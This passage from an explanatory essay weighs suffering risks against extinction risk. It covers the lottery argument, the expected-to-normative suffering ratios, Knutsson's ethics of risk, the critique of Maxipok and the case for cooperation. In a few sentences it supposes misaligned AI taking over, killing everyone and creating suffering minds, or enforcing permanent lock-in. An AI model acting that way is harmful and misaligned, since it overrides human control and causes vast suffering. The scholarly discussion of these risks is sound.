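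The definition is also too broad, because it adds up suffering across all individuals. Rozas imagines a universe full of beings whose lives are amazing except for a few minutes of a very mild unpleasant sensation. With enough beings, the total suffering is astronomical, so the definition classifies this future as a very serious s-risk. The Center's newer definition does not reliably avoid the problem. If someone expects the future to go extremely well, these mild sensations might make up a large share of the suffering they expect. Requiring the suffering to be severe would exclude this case more directly.

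As an alternative, Rozas considers average well-being, which would be very high in this universe. But an average can be positive despite a great deal of suffering, as it is in the universe with one quarter suffering at an exchange rate of one to one. Perversely, adding more victims to a world where everyone is being tortured also raises the average if the new victims' torture is slightly milder.

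Another option is to count lives in which the bad outweighs the good. This gives the right answer for the mild sensation, since no life there is bad overall. It also counts all 10²⁵ unhappy beings in Althaus and Gloor's example, however many happy ones there are. But a simple count treats a life barely worse than nothing the same as one of constant agony, and it misses severe suffering within lives that are good on balance. Rozas accepts that all the alternatives have unpalatable implications, and argues only that counting total suffering is far from obviously the least bad option.

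## Whether a focus on existential risk leaves suffering out

People who think that a focus on existential risk neglects suffering make two separate complaints. The first is that many people take "existential risk" to mean extinction, so hellish futures can drop out of the discussion even if the definition covers them. The second is that prioritizing humanity's survival may do little to prevent suffering, or may make more of it possible. Clearer terminology would address only the first complaint.

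### Hellish existential catastrophes

The complaint about the word came up in a 2022 online discussion of *What We Owe the Future*, a book by the philosopher William MacAskill that defends longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a leading moral priority. In *My take on What We Owe the Future*, the blogger elifland (2022) criticised MacAskill for underestimating the risk that misaligned AI takes over. In the comments, elifland also expressed concern about s-risks but considered them a type of existential risk.

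A commenter objected that most people who talk about existential risk really mean extinction or the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Advocates might therefore count s-risks as existential risks when trying to persuade people, then discuss only the other kinds. The commenter called this a "motte-and-bailey", which means retreating to a broad, easily defended position when challenged and later returning to a different one. A dictionary definition that includes s-risks would not solve this problem, because the problem is what people go on to discuss.

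The commenter gave no examples and said only that this "can happen". It could also happen without any intent to mislead, since people who use a word mostly for extinction tend to think mostly of extinction.

A reply in the same discussion suggested the term "hellish existential catastrophe" to make clear that some s-risks are existential risks but have an important feature that typical existential risks lack. The forum's wiki entry, *Hellish existential catastrophe*, defines it as a catastrophe that destroys humanity's long-term potential and creates "negative value on an astronomical scale". This distinguishes it from extinction alone. But the term covers only s-risks that are also existential risks, the overlap in Baumann's table, so people worried about the suffering subroutines he describes would still need the term "s-risk".

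Scholarly definitions of existential catastrophe do not settle the matter either. Greaves surveys four broad approaches to defining it and finds the concept of human extinction useful but too narrow for this purpose, because people who study existential risk are at least as concerned about other outcomes that would be similarly bad. By the same reasoning, the category should also include outcomes far worse than extinction. But it would then group an empty universe with a universe of torment, which is what Althaus and Gloor disliked about Bostrom's definition.

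### The lottery argument

The complaint about priorities goes back to the same article, which Althaus and Gloor wrote for the Center on Long-Term Risk. They compared reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets, where each ticket is a possible future. A few tickets win a utopia, and some bring suffering on an unprecedented scale. Preventing extinction buys more tickets but often does little to change what they contain. The lottery is attractive only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering is higher than the ratio the buyer requires. Althaus and Gloor advised people with suffering-focused values to work on reducing the number of terrible tickets.

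Althaus and Gloor expected the future to contain more happiness than suffering, and plausibly quite a bit more, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally. But some prominent effective altruists had privately estimated the ratio of happiness to suffering at a million to one, which Althaus and Gloor considered far too high. Such an extreme forecast would need enormous amounts of evidence, and the record so far does not supply it. They argued that technology has made things worse for farmed animals.

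They also warned that the average across possible futures can be favourable even when most of those futures are not. For example, one of ten equally likely futures might contain 1,000 units of happiness and no suffering, while each of the others contains one unit of happiness and two of suffering. Expected happiness would then be about 56 times expected suffering, but nine of the ten futures would contain more suffering than happiness.

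Baumann presents the same reasoning as a product of two ratios, an idea he credits to Althaus. The expected suffering-to-happiness ratio (ESR) is a forecast of how much suffering the future will contain relative to happiness. The normative suffering-to-happiness ratio (NSR) is a person's exchange rate. As an invented example, suppose two people both expect one unit of suffering for every 100 units of happiness, an ESR of 0.01. The first has an exchange rate of 10, so the product is 0.1. For this person, the suffering cancels out a tenth of the happiness, and the future is worth having. The second has an exchange rate of 1,000, so the product is 10. For this person, the same future is not worth having, because it would take ten times as much happiness to make up for the suffering.

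A product above 1 means that, by a person's own values, the expected suffering outweighs the expected happiness. A measure that made survival more likely and changed nothing else would then make the expected outcome worse. Few real measures affect only the chance of survival. Preventing a world war, for example, may also leave a kinder society. The comparison also gives extinction a value of zero, but an AI that killed everyone might go on to create minds that suffer.

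The product also doesn't determine what anyone should work on. For the person with the exchange rate of 10, a surviving civilization is worth 100 minus 10, or 90, so raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.9. If survival is already 80% likely, halving the suffering in surviving civilizations adds 4. This person wants humanity to survive, but would still do better to work on suffering if both projects were feasible at the same cost.

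It is hard to say whether s-risks or extinction risks are easier to reduce. Althaus and Gloor argued that creating vast happiness without vast suffering is like hitting a bull's-eye, while steering away from whole classes of very bad outcomes might be easier. This is a fair comparison between building utopia and preventing astronomical suffering. But preventing extinction also means steering away from a class of bad outcomes, so the argument does not show that s-risks are easier to reduce.

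Views on which no amount of happiness can outweigh severe suffering do not fit this framework, because they have no finite exchange rate. Any expectation of severe suffering, however small, makes the product infinite. A future with one torture victim then gets the same score as a future with 10²⁵ victims, though people who hold such views would prefer the first. They can still rank futures by the amount of severe suffering, but not by the ratio of suffering to happiness.

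### Imposing risks on people who cannot benefit

The complaint about priorities can be made without an exchange rate between harms and benefits. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Knutsson (2025), a philosopher at Stockholm University and the Center for Reducing Suffering, draws on the ethics of risk, which asks when it is acceptable to expose other people to possible harm. Knutsson argues that anyone who imposes a risk of extreme suffering on others without their consent needs a strong justification, and that it is not enough for other people to stand to gain more than the victims would lose.

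He thinks such a risk is especially hard to justify for a "pure benefit", meaning one that does not reduce anything bad. It seems right for a driver to slightly increase the danger to pedestrians while rushing a badly injured person to hospital, if this gives the patient a good chance of avoiding chronic pain. It would not seem right to drive the same way only to make somebody's pleasure more intense.

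Knutsson applies this to efforts to settle space and fill it with happy lives, which risk extreme harm to future people who cannot consent to it. The people harmed would also not be the ones who benefit, because a wonderful future and a terrible one would develop so differently that they would almost certainly contain different individuals. Unlike a patient who agrees to a dangerous operation that may cure them, the victims in the terrible future would never have had a chance of living in the wonderful one.

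Knutsson also denies that the absence of new happy lives is a disaster. He sees nothing bad about a lifeless planet staying lifeless. Extinction would still involve the deaths and suffering of those alive at the time, and he would treat these like any other deaths and suffering. He concludes that people trying to prevent extinction should generally limit themselves to measures that also reduce, or at least do not increase, the risk of severe, large-scale suffering. Preventing the worst global conflicts would qualify.

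The argument is more persuasive about settling space than about preventing extinction. A scientist who stops a deadly pandemic saves people who already exist, and that is not a pure benefit. If their distant descendants cause astronomical suffering, many other people's choices will have come in between, whereas the speeding driver endangers the pedestrians directly. Knutsson himself says it is sometimes unclear what counts as imposing a risk. The lifeless planet is an easy case because nothing there has ended. Someone could feel no regret about it and still see a great loss in the end of a civilization that might have flourished for millions of years.

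### Utopia and the value of keeping options open

Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, would say that Knutsson leaves out most of what is at stake. With the forecast used above and an exchange rate of one to one, a surviving civilization is worth 99 and an empty universe is worth 0. Baumann accepts that, on views like this, a utopian future can outweigh s-risks. On these views, reducing s-risks remains valuable, but ensuring that humanity has a cosmic future at all is more important.

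The argument from option value is meant to appeal to people with other exchange rates too. Extinction is irreversible, but survivors can keep thinking about ethics and change course. If they concluded that the risk of suffering outweighed everything else, they could decide not to settle other planets. Althaus and Gloor agreed that uncertainty about ethics can give even people who care strongly about suffering a reason to welcome some efforts to preserve humanity's options.

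But an option is valuable only if the people who hold it are able and willing to use it. Baumann raises doubts about both when discussing a slightly different question, whether we should leave s-risks to future generations. By the time the danger is obvious, society may already be on a path it cannot leave. Even if later generations could prevent s-risks, they might not care enough to do so.

The two doubts are worse together, because the futures that most need correcting are likely to be the ones whose rulers are least interested in correcting them. Suppose nine out of ten surviving civilizations are thoughtful and the tenth is indifferent to suffering. The thoughtful ones will use their freedom to remove what little suffering they have, but the indifferent one will let its suffering continue, so option value will help least in the civilization that needs it most.

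This reply weakens the argument from option value but doesn't defeat it, because many civilizations might be neither wise nor callous. A society that created suffering digital minds out of ignorance could stop once it understood what it was doing, provided nobody had made the arrangement permanent. The strength of the argument therefore depends largely on who holds power and which decisions become irreversible.

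### The case against a single priority

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, a January 2026 paper for Forethought, MacAskill and Assadi make such decisions central to their case against Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximizing the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. They accept that existential risk matters but deny that it should be the sole priority of people who care about the long-term future. Their argument does not assume a suffering-focused view.

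They imagine that terrorists with advanced biological weapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also permanently entrench authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable. Maxipok favours the government. To see why they think this is a mistake, let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. An action that changes these from P₀ and K₀ to P₁ and K₁ changes expected value by

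(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀).

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making the surviving future better. If the surviving future is worth 100 without the government and 95 with it, the first term is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the second is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. The total is −4, so the government does more harm than good.

Such trade-offs matter only if decisions made soon can have permanent effects. MacAskill and Assadi think that some kind of lock-in, a state that civilization is extremely unlikely ever to leave, is at least as likely this century as extinction. For instance, advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, or the first groups to claim distant star systems might be able to defend them forever. They recommend work on the rights of digital beings, how space is governed and how power is distributed.

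They discuss futures worse than extinction while considering one possible defence of Maxipok, the idea that there is an upper limit to how good a future can be. Perhaps a hundred billion people living wonderful lives would already come close to it. MacAskill and Assadi reply that badness has no similar limit. They describe an "Infernotopia", in which all the resources of the solar system support beings in excruciating pain, and a gamble that would either make this hell ten times larger or end civilization painlessly before it began. It is at least fairly plausible, they argue, that the larger hell would be ten times as bad. In that case, the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of the painless end is above 90%. (The article puts the threshold at a probability below 0.1, which is right for the chance of the larger hell.)

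If there is a limit to how good a future can be but not to how bad, a terrible future can outweigh the best one even when it is very unlikely. There are about 10²² star systems within reach, so a universe devoted to torment would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Any chance of it above one in 10²² would give humanity's survival a negative expected value. MacAskill and Assadi do not endorse this conclusion, but use it to show that an upper limit on value is a poor defence of Maxipok, since such a limit might make promoting extinction one of the best things to do.

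One reader doubted that such hells were likely, because people whose lives were worse than death could end them. The reader made an exception for suffering that someone creates as a threat, but the exception should also cover the suffering of beings that cannot choose to end their lives, such as farmed animals and Greta, the digital servant in Daniel's talk.

Another objection was that many lock-ins are themselves existential catastrophes. The reader who raised it suspected that most lock-ins with predictable effects would leave the future less than a tenth as good as it could have been, so anyone following Maxipok would already be trying to prevent them. The reader added that Bostrom had offered Maxipok only as a rule of thumb, which can be useful despite exceptions, and conceded that an even division of the universe between a good civilization and a bad one would be an exception. The remaining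 disagreement is about how many lock-ins do moderate damage, and neither side has data on that.

MacAskill and Assadi share some practical interests with s-risk researchers, such as the treatment of digital minds and the danger of dictators, but they mainly want to improve the futures in which humanity avoids existential catastrophe. S-risk researchers also want to make the catastrophes themselves less terrible. The formula has no term for this, because it gives every existential catastrophe a value of zero. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI destroys humanity's potential and creates a hell worth −50. If developers could ensure that such an AI never created suffering minds, they would raise expected value by 10. Neither P nor K would change, so the formula would show no gain. MacAskill and Assadi acknowledge, in their discussion of hells, that the best action might be to make some very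 bad futures less bad.

Longtermists' priorities may be moving in a similar direction. According to the forum post *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, many now concentrate on dangers that they do not expect to kill everyone, such as extreme concentration of power. The post lists sociological factors, the speed of AI progress and worries about American government as possible causes of the shift, which is itself one person's impression. If that impression is right, the complaint that longtermists care only about survival is no longer fair. They could still neglect suffering, though, since a person can oppose a dictatorship without considering the suffering of minds it might create.

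### Why s-risk researchers favour cooperation

Someone who expects the future to contain more bad than good might welcome extinction and even try to bring it about. Althaus and Gloor instead urged people concerned about s-risks to compromise with those who want humanity to have a cosmic future. They recommended working on what could go wrong if humanity survives, to complement efforts to ensure survival rather than fight them.

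Part of the reason is respect for disagreement. Althaus and Gloor admitted that putting anything above s-risks might feel unacceptable to some readers, but they thought that other views are often legitimate too. They also recommended dealing with moral uncertainty by imagining a parliament where each moral view has votes in proportion to its plausibility. Suffering reduction would get many of the votes, but not all of them.

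Cooperation also has practical advantages. If one group spent a million dollars on making extinction less likely and another spent a million on making it more likely, their efforts might cancel out, leaving neither with money to prevent wars or protect digital minds. Both groups are small, and Althaus and Gloor thought that people who do not care about the long-term future at all were a problem for both. Baumann adds that almost every moral view counts involuntary suffering as bad, so reducing s-risks is a natural basis for compromise. In return, people with suffering-focused values might help reduce extinction risk.

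An attempt to cause extinction could also fail. If it destroyed civilization but left survivors, they might build a more brutal society, a danger Althaus and Gloor also saw in disaster shelters. Knutsson's principles count against both reckless expansion and causing extinction, which would kill billions of people without their consent. He distinguishes this from an extinction that people chose freely and that involved no suffering.

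The case for cooperation does not establish how much each side should give up, and a group with far more money and influence than the other may see little need to bargain. Still, a compromise could require little of either side. In one online discussion, a participant suggested that everyone spend a little time on the easiest ways to reduce s-risks, while suffering-focused altruists do less that makes the destruction of the world more likely. Another participant supported the compromise.
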